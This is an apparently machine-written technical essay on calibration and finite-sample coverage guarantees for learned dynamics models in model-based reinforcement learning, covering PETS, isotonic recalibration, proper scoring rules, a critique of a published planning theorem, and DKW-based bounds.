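# Calibrated confidence for learned models in reinforcement learning, and its missing finite-sample guarantees

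## Learned models, calibrated probabilities and coverage guarantees

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (for a walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), chooses an action (a torque for each motor) and receives a reward, a single number. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π. A policy can be random, giving each action a probability in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the discounted sum of rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as the same reward now.

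The dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The agent usually does not know T. Model-free methods do not learn T; they learn from rewards alone which actions work best, which takes many interactions. Model-based methods fit an approximation T̂, the learned dynamics model, to recorded transitions and simulate actions in it before taking them, which can greatly reduce the number of interactions needed. The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) matched leading model-free methods on half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization.

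Researchers tend to call a learned dynamics model a world model when it is large or works on images. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), notes that the term is used narrowly in reinforcement learning, for a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, and much more loosely elsewhere, where it can mean any general-purpose simulator. Its examples include the Dreamer agents, which learn behaviour inside the model's own compressed representation of the world, and MuZero, a DeepMind system that predicts only the quantities planning requires. Newer large models include DeepMind's Genie, NVIDIA's Cosmos and Meta's V-JEPA 2.

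### Planning, and why one predicted state is not enough

A common way to plan with such a model is model predictive control. From the current state, the agent generates many candidate action sequences of a fixed length. It simulates each sequence with the model, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, and adds up the predicted rewards. Each simulated run is called a rollout. The agent then takes only the first action of the sequence with the highest total, observes the resulting state, and plans again.

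*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2025) lists three other uses of rollouts: to provide extra training data for a model-free agent, to pass gradients back to the policy, and to stabilize estimates of future reward. In all of these uses, a small error in one predicted state carries into every later prediction, and within a few steps the simulated data can be bad enough to harm the policy trained on them.

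A single predicted next state also hides risk. If a car slides off an icy bend one time in ten, the most likely next state is still on the road, and a planner that uses only that state will take the bend at full speed. The planner's objective is expected reward, which weights the crash by its probability. The agent therefore needs a distribution over next states with approximately correct probabilities.

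### Where the distribution comes from

A learned model's predictions involve two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, which no amount of data removes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine the dynamics, and it would vanish with unlimited data. Chua and colleagues' method, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), uses a separate component to model each.

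For the aleatoric part PETS uses a probabilistic neural network. In place of one predicted value, the network outputs the mean μ and variance σ² of a bell curve over the next state. Training minimises, for each coordinate of the state and summed over the recorded transitions,

(μ − s′)² / σ² + log σ².

The left-hand term grows when the error is large relative to the predicted spread, and the logarithm grows with the spread, so a network that predicts a huge variance everywhere also does badly.

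To capture epistemic uncertainty, PETS trains an ensemble of five such networks, each on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. The five roughly agree where data are plentiful, but nothing forces them to agree far from the data, so their disagreement measures this uncertainty. To plan, PETS simulates many particles from the current state. Each particle draws its next state from one of the five networks, and the planner averages the rewards over all the particles. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell had already combined probabilistic networks with ensembles in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), though not for planning. According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, most recent model-based methods still roll their models forward the way PETS does.

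Dropout takes less computation because it needs only one network. It switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting (learning the accidents of the training data), and practitioners normally disable it afterwards. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) kept it on when making predictions. They passed the same input through the network many times with different units missing, then used the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their variance plus a constant as its uncertainty. They also showed that this amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a type of probability distribution over functions. In one test, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa and extrapolated far beyond them. The predictions were senseless with dropout on or off, but only the network with dropout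 on gave a wide band of uncertainty.

None of this makes the probabilities correct. Chua and colleagues warn that a probabilistic network's variance can take arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data. Frauenknecht and colleagues find that drawing from different networks along a rollout adds randomness that the environment does not have, so the predicted spread is too wide. The predicted spread can also be too narrow. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) shows a Bayesian neural network whose 90% interval misses most of the observations.

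### Calibration

A forecaster, meaning any model that outputs a probability distribution over outcomes, is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition for a dynamics model with discrete states as

Pr( S′ = s′ | T̂(s′ | S, A) = p ) = p, for every state s′ and every p between 0 and 1.

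The capital letters stand for a state, action and next state drawn at random from some distribution. When the model assigns probability 0.8 to a transition, that transition should happen 80% of the time.

With continuous states any exact value has probability zero, so the definition uses quantiles. Let F be the predicted cumulative distribution for a given state and action. Its p-quantile F⁻¹(p) is the value below which the forecast places probability p. The model is calibrated if

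Pr( S′ ≤ F⁻¹(p) ) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a forecaster is calibrated, the outcome should fall below the predicted 95% quantile 95% of the time, and between the 5% and 95% quantiles 90% of the time. To check this on held-out data, Kuleshov and colleagues pick a set of levels p, count how often the outcome fell below each predicted quantile, and plot the observed share against p. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the straight line where the observed share equals p. The sum of the squared gaps from that line is one measure of calibration error.

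The quantile definition averages over all states and actions, so a model can satisfy it while being overconfident in some of them. For example, a robot might spend half its time on rough ground and half on smooth. If the model's 90% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time on rough ground and 100% of the time on smooth, they contain it 90% of the time overall. The model then passes at that level despite being overconfident on rough ground, where the robot is likely to fall. The discrete definition groups predictions by the probability the model gave, but it still averages over all the states in which the model gave that probability, so calibration is always relative to a stated distribution of inputs.

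### Sharpness and proper scoring rules

A forecast can be calibrated and still not help anyone make a decision. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide when to take an umbrella. A colleague announces 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. He is also calibrated, but his forecasts are sharper, meaning that the probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. For a continuous outcome, a sharp forecast is a narrow one, and Kuleshov and colleagues measure sharpness by the variance of the predicted distribution. A dynamics model that always returns the overall distribution of next states, regardless of the state and action, is calibrated too, but a planner can't use it to choose between actions because it predicts the same distribution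 for every action.

*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) illustrates this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. Each day's outcome came from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean that varied from day to day. An ideal forecaster knew the mean and issued the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster issued the long-run distribution, with variance 2, every day. Their 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% and 90.7% of the time, so coverage hardly distinguished them, but the intervals' average widths were 3.29 and 4.65. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because sharpness depends only on the forecast, so a confidently wrong forecast can also be sharp.

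A proper scoring rule measures both qualities with a single number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by announcing the distribution she believes in, and strictly proper if no other announcement does as well. One example is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the penalty (q − y)², where q is the announced probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When the true chance of rain is 0.3, the expected penalty is lowest at q = 0.3. The absolute error |q − y| is improper because its expected value here is lowest at q = 0, so the forecaster would score best by ruling rain out.

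In the town above, the base-rate forecaster's average Brier penalty is 0.21 and her colleague's is 0.09. Both are calibrated, so the difference comes entirely from sharpness. Malik and colleagues use the more general fact that any proper score splits into a calibration term, a sharpness term and a constant. Two models can therefore have equal scores and very different calibration.

Probabilistic networks are trained with a proper score, the logarithmic one, yet they come out miscalibrated. Part of the reason is that deep networks typically overfit, as *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) explains. They assign too much probability to the outcomes in their training data and are then overconfident on new examples, even from the same source.

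### Prediction sets and two kinds of guarantee

An agent does not always need the full distribution. A self-driving car can avoid hitting a pedestrian by staying out of a region that very probably contains the pedestrian's path. Such a region is a prediction set, given by a rule C that maps an input x (for a dynamics model, a state and an action) to a set C(x) of possible outcomes. Its coverage is the probability that C(x) contains the true outcome y, and its miss rate is one minus the coverage. High coverage alone is easy to achieve, since the set of all outcomes never misses, so prediction sets should also be small, for the same reason that forecasts should be sharp.

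In practice somebody has to choose the size of the sets, and does so on a calibration set Z of n held-out examples. The usual target is marginal coverage, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define as

Pr( y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − ε.

This probability averages over everything random, including which n examples happened to land in the calibration set. Park and colleagues ask for more. They want a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which has one probability inside another:

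Pr over Z [ Pr over (x, y) ( y ∈ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ε is the highest acceptable miss rate, δ is the acceptable risk of drawing a calibration set that leads to a miss rate above ε, and n is the number of examples in the calibration set Z, each drawn independently from the same distribution as the test example (x, y). The inner probability is over new examples, with the calibration set and the fitted prediction set held fixed, and the outer probability is over draws of the calibration set. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, at most 1% of calibration sets lead to a prediction set that misses more than 10% of the time.

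Conformal prediction builds prediction sets from a quantile of the model's error scores. Its standard "split" version guarantees marginal coverage, which is an average over calibration sets, but nearly all users have only one calibration set, and its coverage can fall below the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of coverage across calibration sets for independent data without tied scores. With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, coverage averages 90% with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and nearly half of all calibration sets give less than 90%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to just under one point. They also construct a much worse case using "full" conformal prediction, in which the scores may depend on the entire data set. With a contrived score, a procedure with a valid 90% marginal guarantee produces sets that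 miss every new outcome for close to one in ten large data sets.

Both guarantees are finite-sample because they hold at the stated n, whereas an asymptotic guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data. Neither marginal nor PAC coverage guarantees anything about a particular state, so the robot on rough ground is no better protected than before. Both also assume that new examples come from the distribution that produced the calibration set. That assumption can easily fail for an agent whose own policy determines which states it visits.

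In 2019, Malik and colleagues brought calibration to learned dynamics models such as PETS. They fitted a small correction to the models' probabilities on held-out transitions and reported better planning. They describe the corrected forecasts as calibrated "in the limit of enough data", but an agent starts planning with a finite number n of recorded transitions. In 2020, Park and colleagues reviewed work on calibrated prediction, including that paper, and observed that these approaches lack PAC guarantees. It remains open what the correction guarantees at that n, and whether the guarantee still holds once the agent acts on the corrected forecasts.

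## What recalibration does and what is proved about planning with it

Recalibration corrects a trained model's output probabilities without changing the model itself. The idea comes from classification, where Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that maps a classifier's scores to observed frequencies. Kuleshov and colleagues extended it to forecasts of continuous quantities, and Malik and colleagues then added this extension to the planning loop of a reinforcement learning agent.

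### The correction, step by step

The method needs a forecaster that returns a cumulative distribution F for every input, and a calibration set of n held-out examples. It has four steps.

1. Evaluate each predicted distribution at the outcome that occurred, u = F(y). This is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome no larger than the observed one.
2. For each of these n values, compute the share of the n values that are no larger than it.
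3. Fit a rising curve R, from probabilities to probabilities, to the n pairs (value, share).
4. Replace every later forecast F(y) by R(F(y)), written R∘F.

Suppose a model forecasts a robot's forward speed as a normal distribution. On one held-out step the forecast had a mean of 2.0 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the robot moved at 2.175. That is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution has 96% of its probability below that point, so u = 0.96. Ten such steps, in rising order, might give:

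| Value u | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of values ≤ u | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

If the forecaster were calibrated, the values of u would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. These values cluster near 0 and 1, so the outcomes fell in the tails of the forecasts too often. The model is therefore overconfident. Its central 80% intervals, which run from 0.1 to 0.9 on this scale, contain only four of the ten outcomes.

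For step 3, Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error. The ten points already increase, so the fitted R passes through all of them. Since R(0.96) = 0.8, the speed at the model's 96% quantile becomes the 80% quantile after recalibration.

Suppose the model forecasts a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2 for a new step. Its own 80% interval runs from 2.74 to 3.26. The corrected interval runs between the levels where R equals 0.1 and 0.9, which are 0.01 and 0.98. The original forecast's quantiles at those levels are 2.53 and 3.41, so the corrected interval is about 70% wider. Intervals built this way contain eight of the ten calibration outcomes. The median also moves from 3.00 to 2.97, because R(0.45) = 0.5.

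With unlimited data the correction is exact. Let U be the value F(Y) for a randomly chosen example, and let R be its true distribution function, R(p) = Pr(U ≤ p). If R is continuous and strictly rising, then

Pr( R(U) ≤ p ) = Pr( U ≤ R⁻¹(p) ) = R( R⁻¹(p) ) = p,

which is the quantile definition of calibration applied to R∘F. With n examples, R is only an estimate of that function. Kuleshov and colleagues accordingly promise calibrated forecasts "given enough i.i.d. data", meaning independent draws from a single distribution. Neither they nor Malik and colleagues put a number on "enough".

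The guarantee also depends on the type of curve used for recalibration. Isotonic regression can approach any rising function as data accumulate. Platt scaling fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with only a few adjustable parameters. If the true R has another shape, some miscalibration remains however large the calibration set is. Malik and colleagues use a sigmoid in their robot experiments.

Kuleshov and colleagues advise fitting R on data not used to train the model or, when data are scarce, splitting the data into folds and averaging several models. In their own benchmark tests, however, they fitted R on the training set and saw no significant overfitting.

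### What a single curve cannot correct

R takes only a probability level as input, so it applies the same correction in every state. It cannot help the robot whose model is overconfident only on rough ground, because the mistakes on the two kinds of ground cancel out before R is fitted. Malik and colleagues note the related limitation that recalibration can produce calibrated but diffuse intervals when the forecasts do not all come from the same family of distributions.

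R also adds no information about which inputs are risky. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that the method works even on a model that predicts a single number, if the distance between the outcome and the prediction replaces F. The resulting intervals are calibrated but have the same width for every input.

Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, used this to object to the definition itself. The points in step 3 always rise, so isotonic regression always fits them perfectly, and any forecaster comes out calibrated up to sampling error, even if its predicted uncertainty is pure noise. In their example, the outcome y follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster ignores the input, draws a random number z from the same distribution, and predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very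 heavy tails) centred on 0 with width |z|. The ratio of two independent normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, so F(y) is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The forecaster is therefore perfectly calibrated by the quantile definition, even though its predicted width is unrelated to the outcome.

*CRUDE* (2020), a paper on a competing recalibration method, replies that this criticism neglects the distinction between calibration and sharpness, and that calibration was never meant to reward informative widths. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it does little for a planner, which compares the forecasts for different actions and needs the wide ones to belong to the risky actions. Levi and colleagues propose a stricter condition: for every σ², the forecasts with predicted variance σ² must have an average squared error of σ².

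Distribution calibration is a stricter condition still. It requires that, among all the occasions on which the model issues the same forecast F, the outcomes follow F. *Distribution Calibration for Regression* (2019) proves that this implies quantile calibration and explains why the converse fails. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2021), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, call quantile calibration a "limited notion" and enforce distribution calibration with a recalibrator that receives a summary of the whole forecast, such as nine of its quantiles. In their illustration, the 2018 method relabels a network's 99% interval as a 90% interval everywhere, while the newer method keeps the original 90% interval where it is narrow and widens it where it is wide. They prove that, with enough data, their correction does not worsen a proper score, but they expect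 it to make the forecasts less sharp.

### The loop with recalibration added

Malik and colleagues add one fitting step to ordinary model-based reinforcement learning. The agent plans with its current model, acts, and adds the new transitions to its record. It splits the record into a training set and a calibration set, trains the dynamics model T̂ on the training set, and fits the recalibrator R on the calibration set. It then plans with the recalibrated model R∘T̂ and repeats the cycle until it performs well enough. The planner and the method for training the model stay the same. For discrete states, R can be Platt scaling.

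To check the result, Malik and colleagues use the same plot and the same sum of squared gaps as Kuleshov and colleagues, which they call the reliability curve and the calibration loss. In the robot example, the observed shares at the levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so the loss is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.10. After recalibration, the loss on the same ten steps is zero because R passes through those ten points. The loss is informative only on data used to fit neither the model nor R, and Malik and colleagues advise measuring it on such data.

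For their robot tasks, Malik and colleagues use a variant of PETS, the ensemble of five probabilistic networks described above, as the base model. At every simulated step, this variant computes the mean and variance of all its particles and redraws the particles from a single normal distribution. Malik and colleagues insert a separate sigmoid recalibrator for each coordinate of the state at that point and refit the recalibrators after every trial.

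Recalibrating each coordinate separately leaves the joint forecast unchecked. If a state has ten coordinates with independent errors, and each coordinate's 90% interval is correct, all ten intervals contain their outcomes at the same time only 35% of the time. If the errors are dependent, the figure could be higher or lower, and which it is cannot be determined from the ten recalibrators. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that exact recalibration is computationally intractable for forecasts that do not factor into separate coordinates, so approximations are needed.

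R is also fitted only to one-step predictions. Each calibration example starts from a state the robot visited, but from the second step of a rollout onwards, the model predicts from a state it has simulated. One-step calibration therefore does not guarantee that the forecast five steps ahead is calibrated. A planner relies on these later forecasts because it adds up rewards over the whole rollout.

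### The case for calibration over sharpness

Malik and colleagues argue that if two models have the same proper score, an agent is much better off planning with the better calibrated one than with the sharper one, because planning consists of computing expected rewards.

They illustrate this with a good state worth +1 and a bad state worth −1. Suppose an action taken in the good state keeps the agent there 80% of the time, but the model predicts 60%. The true expected reward is 0.6 and the model's estimate is 0.2, an error that could easily make a worse action look better. If the model overconfidently predicts 0%, the agent may never try the action and so never collect the data that would correct the mistake. The same problem affects algorithms that explore by picking the action with the highest plausible reward. They pass over the best action if the interval for its reward is too low and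 too narrow.

This matters most in cases like the icy bend. Suppose taking it fast is worth 1 if the car stays on the road, taking it slowly is worth 0.5, and sliding off the road is worth −10. With a one-in-ten chance of sliding, going fast has an expected value of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the car should slow down. With a model that predicts no chance of sliding, the expected value comes out as 1, and the car wrongly goes fast. If the car slides in a tenth of the held-out cases where the model predicts no slide, recalibration raises the predicted chance to one in ten, and the car slows down.

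### The lemma and the theorem

Malik and colleagues back this intuition with a lemma and a theorem, both for discrete variables. In the lemma, Q(y | x) is a model that predicts Y from X and is calibrated in the discrete sense. Then for any function g of the outcome, the model's average prediction of g is correct:

E[ g(Y) ] = E over X [ Σ_y Q(y | X) g(y) ].

To prove it, fix an outcome y and group the inputs by the probability p that the model gives to y. By calibration, y occurs in a share p of each group. Summing over the groups gives

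Pr( Y = y ) = Σ_p p · Pr( Q(y | X) = p ) = E[ Q(y | X) ].

Multiplying by g(y) and adding up over all outcomes completes the proof.

The theorem applies this to a policy π and its stationary distribution σ, the fixed frequencies with which π visits states after running for a long time. If the current state is a random draw from σ, so is the next one. Malik and colleagues define the value of the policy, V(π), as the average over σ of V(s), the expected discounted return from state s. The theorem states that if a model T̂ is calibrated on the transitions π produces in its stationary distribution, then V(π) is the same under T̂ as under the true dynamics.

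The printed proof has a gap. It writes the value under the model as

V̂(π) = E_σ[ r(s) ] + γ · E_{(s,a)} E_{s′∼T̂}[ V(s′) ],

where r(s) is the reward in state s, and then uses the lemma to replace the model's next states by real ones. But the V inside the expectation is the value function of the real environment. Someone evaluating the policy in the model does not have it, and has to use the model's own value function V̂. As printed, the argument covers an agent that takes one simulated step and then continues in the real world.

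The result survives with a different argument. Apply the lemma with g = V̂. This gives

V̂(π) = E_σ[ r(s) ] + γ · E_{s′}[ V̂(s′) ],

with s′ now distributed like the real next states. Because σ is stationary, those next states also follow σ, so the last expectation is V̂(π) itself. Writing r̄ for the policy's average reward per step, E_σ[ r(s) ], the equation becomes V̂(π) = r̄ + γV̂(π), and therefore

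V̂(π) = r̄ / (1 − γ).

The same steps with the true dynamics give V(π) = r̄ / (1 − γ). The two values are equal, as the theorem states, but the reason has little to do with the model's quality.

*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) had already derived this identity for the true dynamics in four lines, and Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) discuss it in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. If the starting state is drawn from the stationary distribution, every later state has the same distribution, so the expected reward at every step is r̄ and the expected discounted return is r̄ times a constant. An agent can estimate r̄, and therefore the number in the theorem, by averaging the rewards it received while following π, without a dynamics model, calibrated or not.

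The theorem thus covers an average over the states visited by the policy that generated the data. It does not cover the value of a single state, a single action, or any other policy, and choosing a better policy requires at least one of these.

The proof's lemma also requires only a weak form of calibration, in which the model's average probability for each outcome equals the outcome's overall frequency. Statisticians call this marginal calibration. A badly miscalibrated model can satisfy it, and Kuleshov and colleagues had rejected it as too weak for their purposes.

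Quantile calibration, which the method enforces when states are continuous, does not imply the lemma's condition. The random-width forecaster of Levi and colleagues is a counterexample. On average, its forecasts put about 16% of the probability on outcomes beyond ±3, but the actual outcomes are standard normal and fall there only 0.3% of the time. If the agent is penalized for leaving that range, the forecaster overestimates the expected penalty by a factor of about sixty, even though it is perfectly calibrated at every quantile. The lemma therefore does not extend to the kind of calibration that Malik and colleagues aim for in their robot experiments. Distribution calibration would be enough, since it makes the average forecast match the average outcome.

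### A calibrated model that cannot tell actions apart

A small example shows how much the theorem leaves open. It again has two states, with rewards +1 and −1, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent in its current state with probability 0.9, and "switch" moves it to the other state with probability 0.9. The agent collects its data by choosing each action with probability 0.5. Its next state is then equally likely to be either one, so it spends half its time in each and its mean reward is 0.

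The best policy is to stay in the good state and switch in the bad one. It reaches the good state with probability 0.9 at every step, so its mean reward is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

A flat model that gives each state a probability of 0.5 whatever the agent does is calibrated, because each state follows half the time in the data. An overconfident model treats both actions as certain to succeed. It is miscalibrated, because the transitions it gives probability 1 happen only 90% of the time, and those it gives probability 0 happen 10% of the time.

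| Model | Probability that an action succeeds | Calibrated | Mean reward predicted for the best policy (truth: 0.8) | Best policy found | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dynamics | 0.9 | yes | 0.8 | yes | 0.09 |
| Flat model | 0.5 | yes | 0 | no, all policies tie | 0.25 |
| Overconfident model | 1 | no | 1 | yes | 0.10 |

The theorem holds for the flat model, which correctly predicts a mean reward of 0 for the data-collecting policy. But the model also predicts 0 for every other policy, so a planner using it has to break a tie. If the planner chooses to switch in the good state and stay in the bad one, its mean reward is −0.8 instead of the predicted 0.

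The overconfident model also predicts the data-collecting policy's mean reward correctly, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel. So the equality in the theorem holds for both the calibrated and the overconfident model, but the Brier penalty is smaller for the overconfident one.

The model's value for a single state can also be wrong, even for the policy that produced the data. Suppose the agent collects its data by always choosing to stay. It still spends half its time in each state over the long run, so the flat model is still calibrated. With γ = 0.9, the true value of the good state is 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.57, because the agent usually remains there for many steps, but the flat model gives 1. The true value of the bad state is about −3.57, and the model gives −1. The true values and the model's values both average to 0 across the two states, and the theorem covers only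 this average.

Recalibration does no harm here. It would change the overconfident model's probabilities from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1, which are the true dynamics, and would leave the flat model unchanged. Recalibration helps when the model already distinguishes good actions from bad ones and only its probabilities need correcting, so the usefulness of the corrected forecast still depends on the sharpness of the original.

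Malik and colleagues concede part of this in their discussion of limitations. They write that uncalibrated forecasts may still be effective if the model correctly ranks the agent's actions by expected reward, even when its reward estimates are wrong. A model can also pass a calibration test and still lead to poor decisions. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, compared four navigation models that all passed such a test, and one led to collisions in 38% of episodes, against 12 to 18% for the others.

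### What calibration guarantees for decisions

Outside reinforcement learning, calibration comes with guarantees for people who act on forecasts. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) summarise them for yes-or-no outcomes in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*. A decision maker treats the forecast as the true probability and takes the action with the smallest expected loss. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, her average loss equals the loss she expected ("no surprises"), and no other rule for turning forecasts into actions would have done better ("no regrets"). Both guarantees hold for every loss function that depends only on the action and the outcome.

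The person with the umbrella is in this position. Carrying it does not change the weather, so the forecasts stay calibrated whatever she decides. But an agent's action is an input to its dynamics model and helps determine the next state, so acting differently shifts the model's inputs away from the distribution on which it was calibrated. This is how the planner with the flat model could expect 0 and receive −0.8. The "no regrets" property is of little use to the planner either, because it compares only rules that depend on the forecast, and when the forecast is always 0.5, such rules treat every case alike.

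One alternative is to calibrate the predicted values directly. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a predictor of each state's long-run value under a fixed target policy. They call the predictor Bellman calibrated if, among all states with the same predicted value, that value equals the average of the immediate reward plus γ times the predicted value of the next state. Their recalibrator is again a one-dimensional curve, applied to the predicted values and refitted several times because each correction changes the targets. It can use data from a different policy, with a correction for the difference, and has finite-sample guarantees. They treat calibrated dynamics models, such as that of Malik and colleagues, as a separate problem.

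Their condition has the same weakness. They acknowledge that errors in individual states can average out, so calibration is "not a guarantee of value accuracy". A predictor that gives every state the value r̄ / (1 − γ), the number from the theorem, is Bellman calibrated on the policy's stationary distribution. In the two-state example with evenly chosen actions, this predictor gives both states the value 0, although their true values are +1 and −1.

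Van der Laan and Kallus put a number on what is missing. They prove that

error in v ≤ ( √C / (1 − γ) ) × ( calibration error + refinement error ).

The errors are root-mean-square averages over states. C measures how much the states reached later differ from those in the data, and equals 1 if the data come from the policy's stationary distribution. The refinement error is what remains after the best possible relabelling of v's outputs. The constant predictor has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement error of 1, since no single number is closer than 1 to both +1 and −1. Recalibration can reduce only the calibration error. Reducing the refinement error requires changing the original predictor so that it distinguishes states it previously treated as the same.

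## Why the calibration guarantee does not carry over to limited data

Recalibration removes the calibration error completely only if R is the true distribution function of U, but an agent has to estimate R from n held-out examples. Park and colleagues wrote that such methods lack PAC guarantees, which could mean that nobody had proved one or that nobody can. Which of these is true depends on the type of calibration. For quantile calibration, which Malik and colleagues use when states are continuous, a PAC guarantee follows from a standard statistical inequality if the examples are independent and R is flexible enough. When states are discrete, the predicted probabilities themselves have to be calibrated, and no guarantee can hold for every data distribution unless the recalibrated model outputs only a limited number of different probabilities.

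### A guarantee for quantile calibration

More data does not help when no setting of a recalibrator's parameters can correct the model's errors. Temperature scaling, a popular method with one parameter, divides the log-odds of every predicted probability by a fitted constant, so it always maps 0.5 to 0.5. Suppose a model underestimates a robot's speed, and the true speed exceeds the median forecast 70% of the time. Temperature scaling leaves the median unchanged, so the true speed still falls below it 30% of the time instead of 50%, however large the calibration set is.

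Platt scaling has a second parameter and can move the median, but it fails in other cases. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with yes-or-no outcomes in which a model makes four predictions (0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1) equally often. Even the Platt curve fitted with infinite data is miscalibrated in this example. Any guarantee for a sigmoid therefore has to assume that the true curve is a sigmoid.

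The empirical distribution function needs no such assumption. Let R̂(p) be the share of the n calibration values u that are no larger than p. Isotonic regression passes through these shares at the calibration values, and between them it differs from R̂ by at most 1/n. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the largest gap between R̂ and R over all levels p:

Pr( max over p of |R̂(p) − R(p)| > b ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nb²).

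Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for b gives

b = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, R̂ is within b of R at every level at once.

It takes one more step to get from the curve to the forecasts. R(U) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the proof for unlimited data. If R̂(U) ≤ p, then R(U) ≤ p + b, which happens with probability at most p + b. Conversely, R(U) ≤ p − b implies R̂(U) ≤ p. So for every p,

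p − b ≤ Pr( R̂(U) ≤ p ) ≤ p + b,

where the probability is over new examples, with the calibration set held fixed. This is a PAC guarantee for quantile calibration.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, b is 4.3 percentage points, so the outcome could fall below the recalibrated 95% quantile between 90.7% and 99.3% of the time. Each end of a central 90% interval can be off by 4.3 points, so the inequality guarantees only 81.4% coverage. Halving b takes four times as much data, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 examples. For large n, the largest gap exceeds b in almost exactly 5% of calibration sets, so the inequality is not overcautious.

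A dynamics model with ten state coordinates needs ten recalibrators. For all ten bands to hold at the same time with 95% probability, each can have at most a 0.005 probability of failing, which widens b from 4.3 to 5.5 points at n = 1,000.

DKW is a poor tool for very small miss rates. Suppose a user has 5,000 examples and wants a miss rate of at most 1%, with a risk of δ = 10⁻⁵ of drawing a bad calibration set. Then b is 3.5 points. Even with the upper limit set at the largest calibration value, where R̂ = 1, the inequality guarantees only that at most 3.5% of outcomes will exceed it. The band has the same width at every level, although estimates near 0 and 1 vary much less than those in the middle. A binomial calculation for one threshold easily certifies 1% from the same data, and PAC prediction sets use this calculation.

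An agent can have a PAC guarantee for quantile calibration, but keeping the error to about three percentage points requires a few thousand independent held-out examples. The forecaster must also be fixed before anyone looks at those examples. This was not the case in the benchmark tests where Kuleshov and colleagues fitted R on the training data. In robotics, consecutive transitions from one run are not independent.

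### Why a much smaller error bound also exists

Marx, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Modular Conformal Calibration*, proved a finite-sample bound for a whole family of recalibrators and applied it by name to the isotonic method of Kuleshov and colleagues, which Malik and colleagues had taken over. They bound the calibration error at every level by 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 points for 1,000 examples. (The original recipe assigns the i-th smallest value the share i/n, where the theorem expects i/(n + 1). This raises the bound to 2/(n + 1).)

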